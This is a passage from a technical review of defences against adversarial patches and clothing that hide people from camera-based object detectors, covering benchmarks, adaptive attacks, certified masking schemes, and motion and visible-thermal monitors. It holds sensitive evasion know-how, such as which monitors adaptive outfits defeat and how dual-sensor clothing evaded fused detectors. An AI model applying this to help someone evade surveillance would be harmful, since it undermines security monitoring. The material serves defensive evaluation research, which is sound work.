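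- **Angle:** The defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera, with AP 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. The patch is also strongest there, so a good result from the side is weak evidence for the defence.
- **Light:** Brighter light weakened the attacks and improved the defences. A monitor tested only in daylight may therefore disappoint at night.

Defences that did well on pasted patches generally did well on printed ones. The main exception was PAD, which fell behind several defences that had scored lower on pasted patches. It still found and removed the printed patches, but it often mistook people for patches and erased them too. Compression traces are weaker in printed patches, which may have contributed, though the researchers did not test this.

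The 540 frames include only 18 per patch, spread over many combinations of distance, light and angle, so the trends across all patches are more reliable than the result for any single patch or combination.

### A defence for small devices

Many cameras process images on a small built-in computer that could not run PAD or DIFFender at a useful speed. PatchBlock, published in January 2026, runs on such a device's ordinary processor while the detector uses the graphics processor. It works in three steps:

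1. It divides the image into chunks 50 pixels wide and measures the mutual information between each chunk and its neighbours.
2. It finds outliers with an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that repeatedly split the chunks into groups. An unusual chunk ends up alone after only a few splits.
3. It simplifies the outliers with singular value decomposition, which writes a chunk as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. PatchBlock keeps the strongest patterns, with 85% to 90% of the information, and drops the rest.

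Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested PatchBlock on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. A patch lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 78.6% to 3.1%, and PatchBlock restored it to 66.0%. PatchBlock took 0.32 seconds per image, while Jedi took 1.13 seconds and used about three times as much energy. On the larger images used for detecting people, PatchBlock took 1.4 seconds, so it would have to skip most frames of a video.

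The high scores for detecting people may come from very few images. On one image collection, PatchBlock raised the score from 14.28% to 92.86%. A test on 14 people would give these scores if the detector found 2 of them without the defence and 13 with it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not say how many people or images they used.

The PatchBlock paper also describes the loss of accuracy on clean images as minimal, but gives no accuracy figures for clean images with PatchBlock switched on. Those figures matter because PatchBlock treats a fixed share of the most unusual chunks in every image as outliers and alters them, even if there is no patch. For the same reason, its choice of outliers can't be used to detect an attack.

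### Patches the monitor has never seen

A newly computed patch is not in the monitor's training data. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured how much difference this makes. They pasted ten patches into photographs from two standard collections, ImageNet and COCO. They used a large pretrained network to extract features from each image and trained simple classifiers on those features to separate patched images from clean ones.

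The best combination was right 99.3% of the time on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet when the classifier was tested on the same patch it was trained on. The best results fell to 79.9% and 76.9% when it was trained on one patch and tested on the other nine. Adding ordinary image noise, which was also absent from the training data, lowered accuracy by another five to six percentage points. Kumar and Agarwal warn that near-perfect results on familiar patches "can provide a false sense of security". They do not report false alarms separately from missed patches.

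Features from VGG16, an older convolutional network, worked best on familiar patches, giving the 99% results, but a vision transformer did better on new ones. Accuracy on new patches also depended on which patch the classifier had learned from. On COCO, the average across the other nine ranged from 73% to 86%.

Training on a single patch is a harsh test, since a real defender would use many. But the test was also made easier because all ten patches came from one collection, and their makers had optimised them against the same three classifiers. A pattern computed by a different method could be even harder to recognise.

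## What survives an attacker who knows the monitor

Most of the patches in the previous section's tests came from attackers who had ignored the monitor. An attacker with a copy of the monitor can include it in the optimisation. If D stands for whatever the monitor does to an image, the loss in the common objective changes from L(f(A(x, p, t))) to

L(f(D(A(x, p, t))))

and the search then favours patterns that still work after the monitor has processed the image. This is an adaptive attack.

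LGS, which suppresses sharply varying pixels, shows how much an attacker's knowledge of the defence can matter. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, it raised the mean AP of the detector Faster R-CNN from 46.4 to 80.6 against patches computed without it. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attacked the same type of detector with patches computed through LGS. AP was 24.1 with LGS and 37.3 with no defence. The two tests used different patches, so the gap between them is only approximate, but LGS gave no protection in the second.

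An adaptive test, in which the attacker knows the monitor, is more informative than a test on existing patches, which shows only that the monitor stops patterns nobody designed to get past it. The code for many defences is public, and a camera may run the same software for years while attackers improve. An adaptive test may still be harsher than reality, because someone walking past a street camera usually doesn't know which monitor is running.

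### Which defences held in the benchmark

Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on the defences in their benchmark that have no mathematical proof. They plot the scores without listing them, but describe which defences held up and suggest why.

| Defence | Outcome | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|
| PAD | largely unaffected | its large segmentation model gives the attacker's search little guidance |
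| DIFFender | less affected than NutNet | its output is partly random |
| Jedi, Zmask | relatively robust | a pattern without the traits they look for is a weaker attack |
| LGS | bypassed | only some patches have the sharp variation it looks for |
| SAC | easily bypassed | the attacker can optimise against its patch finder |

The explanations for PAD's and DIFFender's resistance are that a successful attack is hard to find. A failed search is weak evidence of security, because a better search may succeed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made this point in their 2018 paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. An attacker can approximate a gradient that a defence hides, or do without one, as Kaznacheev and colleagues did with their forehead patch. PAD is also far too slow for video, which limits its practical use.

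The explanation for Jedi and Zmask is more convincing because it applies however the attacker searches for a patch. If a patch must be highly varied to work, an attacker can't evade Jedi without weakening the patch. But this may be true only of small patches. In adaptive tests by Li and colleagues, a detector with Jedi had an AP of 64.4 against a patch and at most 2.3 against two kinds of adversarial clothing.

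### One outfit against nine defences

In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues suspected that researchers had tested defences on patches too small to challenge them. They began with FNC, which caps unusually strong responses inside the detector without assuming anything about patch size.

In the usual test, each side of the patch is 0.2 times the diagonal of the box around the person. If the box is 200 pixels high and 80 wide, the patch is 43 pixels wide and covers about 12% of the box. A patch 1.5 times as wide covers 26%.

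With patches of the usual size, Faster R-CNN with FNC had an AP above 53 against every patch, including adaptive ones, while the undefended detector had an AP of 37.3. With patches 1.5 times as wide, FNC still kept AP above 60 when the attacker had not accounted for it. Against adaptive patches of that width, the defended detector did no better than the undefended one, a failure that tests with ordinary patches would have missed at every size.

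A board that large would be awkward to carry, but clothes can cover more of the body. Zhang, Hu and colleagues optimised a texture on a simulated dressed figure, using three versions of Faster R-CNN together. One had no defence, one had FNC, and one had been trained on attacked images (adversarial training). They printed the texture on cloth and had the cloth made into a shirt and trousers.

Two people wore the outfit and turned in a circle 4 metres from a camera. The attack succeeded in a frame if no "person" box with a score above 0.5 had an IoU above 0.5 with the wearer. The table gives the success rates for this outfit and for another optimised only on the undefended detector.

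| Defence | Outfit that ignores defences | Outfit optimised on three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD (entropy and pixel gradients) | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| UDF (a protective frame around the image) | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| LGS | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| APE (internal responses) | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| SAC | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 96.1% |
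| FNC | 95.3% | 98.4% |

The single outfit hid its wearers in at least 64.84% of frames whichever defence was running, and in more than 80% when they faced the camera. The optimisation used only two of the nine defences, so the other seven failed against an outfit that had not been optimised to beat them. SAC and NAPGuard gave the same results as no defence, probably because neither found a patch to erase.

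Adversarial training is the clearest example of why adaptive tests matter. The outfit designed without accounting for this defence had a success rate of only 5.5%, but a third outfit, optimised on the adversarially trained detector alone, succeeded in 76.6% of frames.

The trial was small. All the rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 64 frames for each wearer. Every defence protected the same type of detector. The threshold of 0.5 makes hiding easier than the common default of 0.25 would. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe no filmed control with ordinary patterned clothes. In simulation, though, the optimisation clearly mattered, because the undefended detector had an AP of 88.5 for figures in a random texture and 0.03 for figures in an adversarial one.

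SAC also lowered AP on the random texture from 88.5 to 48.5, apparently because it erased many people wearing a busy pattern that was not adversarial. No other defence lowered AP nearly as much, and most left it almost unchanged.

### Training the detector on attacks

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. At each step, the developer's software computes an attack on the current model and then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway:

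minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the attack, y for the correct boxes, and L for the detector's error. The attacker chooses δ to raise L, while training adjusts θ to lower it.

If a hardened detector works, it draws an ordinary bounding box around a person in adversarial clothing and doesn't alert the operator that the person tried to evade detection. An operator who wants to know about such attempts still needs a monitor.

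Most adversarial training uses very faint noise spread over the whole image. PBCAT, by Li and colleagues, combines this noise with visible patches. It places a patch at random inside the bounding box of a person or object, divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half that most affect the detector's error. The noise changes each pixel by at most 4/255 of the full brightness range.

Both parts were necessary. A detector trained only on patches had APs of 1.6 and 0.8 against two kinds of adversarial clothing. Adding the noise raised these figures to 24.9 and 19.5, and choosing the most influential squares raised them much further. But when Li and colleagues doubled the width of the training patch in a version with 16 squares, AP on one kind of clothing fell from 50.8 to 24.6. They suggest that a very large, strong patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

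### Blurring strong contrasts

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a filter that works together with adversarial training. The filter uses a wavelet transform to measure contrast at several scales. At the finest scale, it computes three differences within each two-by-two block of pixels: left against right, top against bottom, and one diagonal against the other. It then replaces each block with a single scaled average and repeats the process on the smaller image, so each round measures coarser detail.

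Suppose each of the two left pixels in a block has a brightness of 0.9 and each of the two right pixels 0.1. The left–right difference is half of (0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1), or 0.8, and the other two differences are zero. The threshold at this scale is 0.17, so the filter blurs the area if the neighbouring blocks are similar. With brightnesses of 0.55 and 0.45, the difference is 0.1 and the filter leaves the block unchanged.

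Faint patterns can therefore pass through the filter, and adversarial training is meant to deal with those. To support combining the two methods, Zhang, Chang and colleagues prove that if no pixel changes by much, the contrasts at every scale also change only slightly. They then assume the converse, that a pattern with little contrast must be a small change to the image, which the proof doesn't show. For example, a plain black shirt has no contrast within its outline, but it differs greatly from a white one. The case for combining the methods therefore rests on the test results.

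The filter would also make a poor alarm. Its designers say that blurring a conspicuous T-shirt doesn't matter, because the detector can find the person without the pattern. But an operator who treated every blurred area as a sign of attack would probably get an alert for each boldly striped shirt.

### How these defences did on clothing

The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision (AP) at detecting people in digital tests under adaptive attack. AdvTexture is the repeating texture by Hu and colleagues, and AdvCaT is the camouflage design. The last three rows come from Zhang, Chang and colleagues, and the others from Li and colleagues. Both papers also tested adversarial training alone, and their results for it differ by less than two points, so the rows are roughly comparable.

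| Defence | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial training, faint noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| NAPGuard with adversarial training | 82.1 | 27.6 | 41.3 |
| Spectral filter alone | 58.8 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| Spectral filter with adversarial training | 88.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

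Even training on faint noise, which was not designed for physical attacks, did far better against clothing than the defences built to find patches. Adding NAPGuard to this training helped a lot against patches but hardly at all against clothing. PBCAT and the filter with adversarial training are clear improvements, but both leave AP near 55 on AdvCaT, compared with 92.5 for PBCAT on the same figures without adversarial clothing.

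The results also depend on the detector. With PBCAT, the transformer-based detector DN-DETR had an AP of only 16.8 against AdvTexture. With the filter and adversarial training, the FCOS detector's AP fell to 31.8 against AdvCaT. Neither defence reduces accuracy much on clean images of people, but the full filter increases processing time from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image, which is too slow to process every frame of a 25-frame-per-second video.

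The physical tests were much less demanding, because they used clothes optimised on an undefended detector. Zhang, Chang and colleagues tested 192 video frames for each of two types of clothing. The filter with adversarial training reached an AP of 100 on both, and adversarial training alone reached 99 and 100. The outfit trial showed that adversarial training does well against such clothes but can do badly against others.

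Jedi is a counterexample to Li and colleagues' argument that digital tests are sufficient. They argue that attacks usually weaken when printed, so a defence that works on a computer should do even better in front of a camera. Jedi had the highest AP of the nine defences against the jointly optimised texture in simulation but came fifth against the printed outfit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues think its good digital result depended on unrealistic rendering.

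Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua is a corresponding author of the outfit study and of both papers proposing these new defences. Hu's laboratory has therefore broken other people's defences and also designed the adaptive attacks used to test its own. Those attacks look serious, but outsiders may find stronger ones.

Attackers can also adapt to adversarial training. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) repeatedly computed patches against YOLOv10, trained the detector to resist them, and computed new patches against the hardened version. Later detectors were more robust, but later patches were also stronger. Against patches newer than those it was trained on, a hardened detector recovered only part of the performance it had on clean images or on people behind plain grey patches.

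### A masking check that comes with a proof

A defence that has survived many attacks may still fail against the next one. Only a certified defence can rule this out, and only within its stated limits. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) gives a simple proof of this kind for models that assign one label to an image.

If a patch can cover at most two neighbouring squares in a six-square row of a grid, three masks, each three squares long, can be placed so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is.

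| Mask | Squares it hides | Patch positions it covers completely |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 | 1–2, 2–3 |
| B | 3–5 | 3–4, 4–5 |
| C | 4–6 | 4–5, 5–6 |

On a six-by-six grid, using the same three positions along each side gives nine square masks, which are enough to cover any two-by-two patch.

Suppose the clean image shows a dog, and the model answers "dog" under every pair of masks, including the same mask twice. The attacker then puts a patch on squares 3 and 4 that makes the model answer "cat". The defence works as follows:

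1. It applies each mask separately. Mask B hides the patch, so the model sees exactly what it would see in the clean image with mask B, and answers "dog". Under A and C, part of the patch is visible and the answer may be "cat".
2. If all the answers agree, the defence returns that answer. It must be "dog", because mask B always gives "dog".
3. If they disagree, the defence takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every second mask to it. With B as the first mask, the patch is already hidden and all the answers are "dog", so the defence returns "dog".
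4. If the first mask leaves the patch visible and gives a wrong answer, adding B hides the patch and produces "dog". The answers disagree, so the defence discards that minority answer.
5. If no minority answer passes, the defence returns the majority answer. This must be "dog", because "dog" would have passed in step 3 if it had been in the minority.

Even if the attacker knows all of this and can choose any pattern, the result is still "dog". On the ImageNet collection, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly. For 62.1% of images, it guaranteed the correct answer against any square patch covering 2% of the picture.

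The proof depends on the size and number of patches. In the row above, a patch on squares 2 to 4 doesn't fit inside any of the masks, and no single mask can hide two patches at opposite ends. A defender can allow for a larger patch by using larger masks, but these hide more of the object, so the model is less likely to be right under every pair of masks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, uses the patch size and the number of masks as its security settings.

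Masking can also provide a certified alarm. The monitor compares the model's prediction for the whole image with its prediction under each mask and raises an alert if any differ. If the model classifies the clean image correctly under every mask, no patch within the limits can change the prediction without triggering an alert. This needs only one round of masking, but an attacker can set off alerts on purpose. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to some images that the model misclassifies or whose masked versions produce different predictions.

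### Certified results for object detectors

An object detector has to find every object in the scene, so its defence needs a different masking scheme. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) divides the image with evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines. For each line, it hides one side and runs the detector on the other, then does the reverse. If a line misses the patch, one side of it is patch-free, and the detector may find the object there.

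The measure of success is certified recall, the share of objects that no patch within the limits can hide. The table gives results on the Pascal VOC and COCO datasets, using the YOLOR detector and a single square patch covering 1% of the image.

| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard, VOC | ObjectSeeker, VOC | DetectorGuard, COCO | ObjectSeeker, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7% | 61.9% | 13.7% | 44.6% |
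| Close to the object | 25.1% | 49.8% | 8.0% | 31.8% |
| Over the object | 12.0% | 21.5% | 3.0% | 18.1% |

A patch that someone wears or holds is over the object, so the last row applies to hiding a person. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because any box that overlaps the object counts, however slightly. DetectorGuard can meet its guarantee by only raising an alert, and it raised false alerts on 2.4% of clean COCO images. At 25 frames a second, that would be about 2,200 false alerts an hour.

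Zheng and colleagues compared both certified defences with ordinary ones, using T-SEA patches. The figures are AP for people with Faster R-CNN.

| Defence | One patch | Two patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.67 | 41.04 |
| DetectorGuard (certified) | 70.63 | 70.04 |
| ObjectSeeker (certified) | 71.45 | 71.03 |
| PAD | 84.74 | 81.31 |
| NutNet | 86.12 | 83.57 |

PAD and NutNet scored higher, but this test used patches computed without regard to any defence. It therefore measures how well each defence handles familiar attacks and does not reflect any guarantee against unknown ones. The AP of 71.45 is not a guaranteed level. Zheng and colleagues give no results for the certified defences with three patches, and they warn that the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

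### Certificates for images that already contain a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate applies to a clean image whose correct label the evaluator knows. A deployed system receives images that may already contain a patch, and it doesn't know their correct labels. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) presents a masking defence that can issue certificates for such images.

MRCert tries to prove that the answer would stay the same for every image that differs from the input by one patch. If the input contains a patch, the clean original is one of those images, so a successful proof means that both get the same answer. The proof has to allow for two patches, the one already present and another that might be added, so MRCert checks combinations of up to four masks.

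Zhou, Wei and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images, each 224 pixels wide. Among the images whose patch fooled the underlying classifier, MRCert correctly labelled and certified 35.1% when the patch was 16 pixels wide and 24.8% when it was 32. PatchCURE, the best earlier masking method, could certify none of them, although it gave the correct label more often overall.

These patches cover only about 0.5% and 2% of the image. MRCert is guaranteed to issue a certificate after any such attack for 38.7% of clean images with the smaller patch and 15.6% with the larger. The method assumes at most one patch on the input, and so far it works only for image classifiers. A certificate means only that the patch didn't change the label, which can still be wrong if the model would have misclassified the clean image. Certifying the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics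 card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

### Why the proof does not extend to a full garment

All these proofs require a masked image that hides the whole pattern but leaves enough of the object to recognise. Masking a small patch on the chest leaves the head, arms and legs visible, but masking an adversarial shirt and trousers hides most of the wearer, so little remains for the detector to recognise.

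The size of the pattern relative to the person therefore matters more than its size relative to the image. Suppose a distant person is 50 pixels tall in a 416 by 416 pixel frame, and their clothes fill an area 38 pixels high and 15 wide. The clothes would fit inside a square covering 1% of the frame, the size used in the ObjectSeeker tests. But hiding the clothes would leave little more than a head and feet, so the check would probably issue no certificate for that person.

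Larger masks cannot defend against adversarial clothing, because they would hide more of the wearer. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues exclude patches that cover the whole object, on the grounds that nobody could detect something completely invisible. People can still see someone in adversarial clothing, but only because they can recognise a person in the patterned area that the mask removes.

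## Monitoring video, other sensors and signs of a live face

A person wearing an adversarial shirt and trousers still walks like a person, gives off body heat and reflects radar. Clothing that hides someone from a detector in single images doesn't necessarily change these signals, so a monitor can compare them with the detector's output. The monitor doesn't have to locate the adversarial pattern, which most single-image defences failed to do against clothing.

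### Objects that vanish between frames

The simplest check over time looks for objects that keep appearing and disappearing, as real objects should not. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes a monitor that looks for this flicker. Imperfect hiding attacks should produce a lot of it. The T-shirt by Xu and colleagues hid its wearer in 57% of frames. If frames were independent, the detector's output would change between 49% of consecutive pairs of frames (2 × 0.57 × 0.43), or about 12 times a second at 25 frames a second. Real misses come in runs, so the true figure would be lower. Detectors also lose distant or half-hidden people without any attack, so a usable monitor has to tolerate some flicker.

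*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) describes a defence that compares the detections in the current frame with those in an earlier one. If they conflict, the software traces which pixels caused the conflict and treats them as the patch. This suits a patch that comes into view after the objects it hides. If someone is already wearing an effective pattern when they enter the scene, the detector misses them in both frames, so there is no conflict to trace.

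Attackers have also started to remove the flicker. *MotionPatch* (2026) simulates pedestrians walking through reconstructed driving scenes and adds a loss that penalises brief recoveries of the detection between consecutive frames. The attack reached an ASR of 84.95% against YOLOv5s with full knowledge of the detector. Attacks that hide the wearer more continuously give a persistence check fewer inconsistencies to detect.

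### A "car" that moves like a pedestrian

Other attacks let the detector find the object but make it assign the wrong class. Man, Muller and colleagues introduced PercepGuard, a monitor for these attacks, in *That Person Moves Like A Car* (2023). It takes the sequence of boxes a tracker has assigned to one object, each described by its position, height and width. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, predicts the object's class from the boxes alone. If the prediction differs from the detector's class, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

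Suppose a pedestrian carries a pattern that makes a detector label them "car". The camera is in a stationary vehicle 10 metres away and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The table compares the pedestrian's box with those of real cars crossing the same view.

| Object | Width × height of the box | Sideways movement in one second |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian labelled "car" | 50 × 170 pixels | 140 pixels |
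| Car at 36 km/h | 450 × 150 pixels | 1,000 pixels |
| Car crawling at walking pace | 450 × 150 pixels | 140 pixels |

A tall, thin box that moves sideways at walking pace fits a person and not a car, so the network should classify it as a person and trigger the alarm. Speed alone would not be enough, because a car in a queue can move as slowly as a pedestrian. To avoid the alarm, the pattern would also have to make the detector draw a much wider box.

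On real driving video, PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary tracks, or one false alarm a minute if 20 objects a minute pass the camera. PercepGuard needed about five frames to decide, which Man and colleagues convert to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their test videos had five frames a second, so five frames covered about a second of movement, and the test doesn't show that 0.17 seconds is enough.

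The attacks in the study made a detector label a car as a person, which could cause a following vehicle to brake hard on a motorway. All but the first row below are adaptive attacks.

| Attack | Test data | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of 60 × 60 pixels, computed without regard to PercepGuard | real video | 100% |
| Patch of 20 × 20 pixels | real video | 98.7% |
| Patch of 60 × 60 pixels | real video | 85.7% |
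| Simulated projection over most of the scene | real video | 42.4% |
| Patch of 60 × 60 pixels, PercepGuard also uses speed data | simulator | 99.4% |
| The same, but the attacker also falsifies the speed data | simulator | 72.7% |

Speed data should help. When one car follows another at 30 mph, the box around the front car barely moves, just as it would around a person standing in front of a parked car. The rear car's speed rules out the parked-car explanation. Man and colleagues credit speed data with raising detection from 85.7% to 99.4%, but the first figure comes from real video and the second from a simulator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of speed data.

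They also drove behind a vehicle with a 40-inch screen mounted on its back, and used a projector in other runs. PercepGuard, with speed data, caught 43 of 45 attacks, including all the adaptive ones. The two it missed were ordinary photographs of people, shown while both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible walking speed. The optimised patches on the screen were only about 20 pixels wide in the camera's view, and adaptive attacks of that size also did badly in the digital tests, so the road tests provide little evidence about larger patterns.

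### Motion checks in other teams' tests

PercepGuard did worse when other researchers tested it. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.781, based on 147 attacked sequences in which cars were meant to pass as pedestrians. A monitor that detects 99% of attacks and has a 5% false alarm rate would score 0.97 on equal numbers of attacked and clean sequences. The paper's own competing defence scored only slightly higher than PercepGuard, at 0.812 to 0.834.

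An attack that doesn't change the object's class can avoid PercepGuard's check almost entirely. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) slightly shifts the boxes around a vehicle so that a self-driving car predicts the wrong path for it. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes.

Xie and colleagues, who designed the umbrella that draws camera drones closer, ran the most thorough adaptive test. They tested their pattern against PercepGuard and VOGUES. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with a separate detector's box and checks whether the person's estimated pose changes naturally over time. The table gives average alarm rates for four trackers, from tests on recorded video with digitally added patterns.

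| What the drone sees | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Person, no umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Person with an ordinary umbrella | not reported | 66.3% |
| Attack that ignores the monitor | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Adaptive attack | 2.8% | 52.4% |

The adaptive attack keeps the shrinking box consistent with a pedestrian's shape and movement, which makes the attack only a little less effective. Against the tracker MixFormer, for example, its effectiveness fell from 78.7% to 76.8% when it also had to evade PercepGuard, and to 69.4% when it had to evade VOGUES. VOGUES raised fewer alarms for the adaptive umbrella than for an ordinary one, so an operator who adjusted VOGUES to tolerate umbrellas would probably let the attack through too.

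In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) reported that adaptive attacks need changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers. This is a serious obstacle for an attacker who needs the changes to be faint, but a printed umbrella can use any colour at full strength. Xie and colleagues' test may not reflect how well the original VOGUES performs, because they had to adapt it from tracking many objects to tracking one, and they retrained its pose check because the original model was not public.

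### Two models and the surrounding scene

A monitor can also compare two models that process the same image. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, pair an object detector with a segmentation model, which outlines each object. The two agree on an object if they give it the same class and their boxes overlap enough. If they agree on n objects, and the detector reports N_det objects and the segmentation model N_seg, the consistency score is

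C = 2 · C_det · C_seg / (C_det + C_seg), where C_det = n / N_det and C_seg = n / N_seg

and a low score triggers an alarm.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving images. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the monitor rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. The best pairs reached an AUC of 0.999. An adaptive attack that pushed both models towards the same wrong answer lowered the AUC to 0.95. For one pair, the average consistency score was 0.91 on clean images, 0.10 when the attack targeted only the detector, and 0.52 under the adaptive attack.

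These attacks added faint noise to the whole image, which filled the detector's output with false objects. Hiding one person changes the output much less. Suppose ten people are in view, the segmentation model finds all ten, and a patch hides one from the detector. Then C_det is 9/9, C_seg is 9/10, and C is 0.95, which is higher than the average for clean images. An operator would notice only by comparing the two models' outputs person by person. If the patch also fooled the segmentation model, both models would miss the person and their outputs would match. Chen and colleagues detected one physical patch that hid a traffic sign, but a single example doesn't show how often the method would work.

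*AD²* (2026) applies the same idea to several cameras. It trains a classifier to recognise normal agreement between overlapping views and between successive frames. This should work well if an attacker has tampered with one camera. But a printed pattern in the overlap is visible to both cameras and may fool them in the same way.

Other monitors check whether an object fits its surroundings. SCEME, one of the methods that Man and colleagues compared with PercepGuard, learns which objects and scenes normally occur together, such as traffic signs and cars. Because SCEME examines single frames, it can't distinguish a pedestrian crossing in front of a stationary car from a vehicle ahead that the detector has labelled "person". Its accuracy also varied with the number of objects in view. Man and colleagues fed SCEME's scene features into PercepGuard's network over five frames, and the combination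 detected 98% of 200 attacked sequences with 3% false alarms. They do not report an adaptive attack on the combination.

### When the camera and another sensor disagree

Radar measures distance directly, so it can expose an attack on a camera's estimate of depth. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes comparing the two sensors' estimates of depth, position and movement, and using any disagreement as a warning.

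When two sensors disagree, it isn't always clear which one is wrong. If the camera places a vehicle 40 metres away and the radar places it at 15, the car might be about to hit the vehicle, or the radar might have picked up a stray reflection. Earlier frames can help show which reading is right. If both sensors placed the vehicle at 16 metres a moment ago, the radar's 15 is much more plausible than a sudden jump to 40. This works only if the sensors made some correct measurements before the attack started.

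In surveillance, the second sensor is more often a thermal camera. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest watching for disagreement between the two cameras but give no measurements of how well this works.

### One outfit for two kinds of camera

Defenders who add a second sensor assume that a pattern made for one sensor will not work on the other. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, made clothes that evade detection in both visible and thermal images. They divided a shirt and trousers into 25-millimetre squares. Each square is either fabric printed with a colour for the visible camera or thin aluminium film that changes the thermal image. Software optimised the colours and film positions together on a simulated body.

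The researchers filmed five volunteers from all sides at distances of 2 to 15 metres, indoors and outdoors, at different times of day. They sampled one pair of images a second, 5,220 pairs in all, so neighbouring samples were less alike than in most trials. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each detector missed the wearer. Three of the detectors combine data from the two cameras, either at the image level (early fusion), inside the network (mid-fusion) or after detection (late fusion).

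| Clothing | Early fusion | Mid-fusion | Late fusion | Visible only | Thermal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.2 | 19.6 | 15.3 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| Random pattern | 15.6 | 21.5 | 15.3 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| Adversarial | 73.5 | 76.5 | 79.2 | 61.2 | 64.4 |

The random pattern had almost no effect, so the optimisation accounts for nearly all of the difference. Combining the cameras did not protect these detectors either. But the attackers knew the detectors' internals, and a box counted only if its confidence was at least 0.6. That high threshold makes hiding easier.

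Zhu and colleagues also tried eight defences, including PAD, NAPGuard and Jedi, and the attack still succeeded in at least 70% of cases. All eight examine or alter images, or retrain the detector, and none checks whether the visible and thermal detectors disagree. The last two columns show that the visible detector missed the wearer in 61.2% of cases and the thermal one in 64.4%. If the misses overlapped as much as possible, the two detectors would disagree in only 3.2% of image pairs, but if the misses were independent, they would disagree in 47%. For ordinary clothes, the same calculation gives 2.2% and 19%. The published rates therefore don't show whether disagreement would distinguish an attacker from anyone else.

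The results do support a simpler rule, which is to accept a detection from either camera. Both detectors missed the wearer in at most 61.2% of pairs, so at least one found the wearer in at least 38.8%. A system using this rule would have detected the wearer fairly often, but it would also have accepted both cameras' false detections.

Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, aim for a patch on a vehicle that keeps working as the temperature changes. They use materials with different emissivity ε, the efficiency with which a surface gives off heat. The radiation a surface emits is

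j = ε · σ · T⁴

where σ is a constant and T is the absolute temperature. Aluminium with an emissivity of 0.15 emits a sixth as much as a ceramic with 0.90 at any temperature, so the pattern should persist in hot and cold weather.

This leaves out the heat that a surface reflects. If the patch is at 27 °C and its surroundings are at 17 °C, the aluminium emits 69 watts per square metre and the ceramic emits 413. Adding the reflected heat raises these figures to about 410 and 453, which differ by only a tenth. If the patch and its surroundings were at the same temperature, the pattern would disappear. Huang and colleagues argue that emission dominates in typical driving conditions, but in this example bare aluminium reflects more heat than it emits. They tested the patch in simulation, so the clothing trial is much stronger evidence that one object can fool both cameras.

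*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) describes heated clothing with a black outer layer that turns transparent above 30 °C and reveals a pattern underneath. If the wearer switches on the heating in view of a camera, a monitor that compares frames over time could detect the change from plain black to patterned.

### Signs of a live face

Presentation attack detection (PAD) checks whether the face in front of a biometric camera is a live person's own. Most methods were developed to detect photographs, screens and masks. The last column of the table shows how a live person with an adversarial patch on the forehead would probably fare.

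| Check | How it exposes a photograph or screen | Live face with a patch |
|---|---|---|
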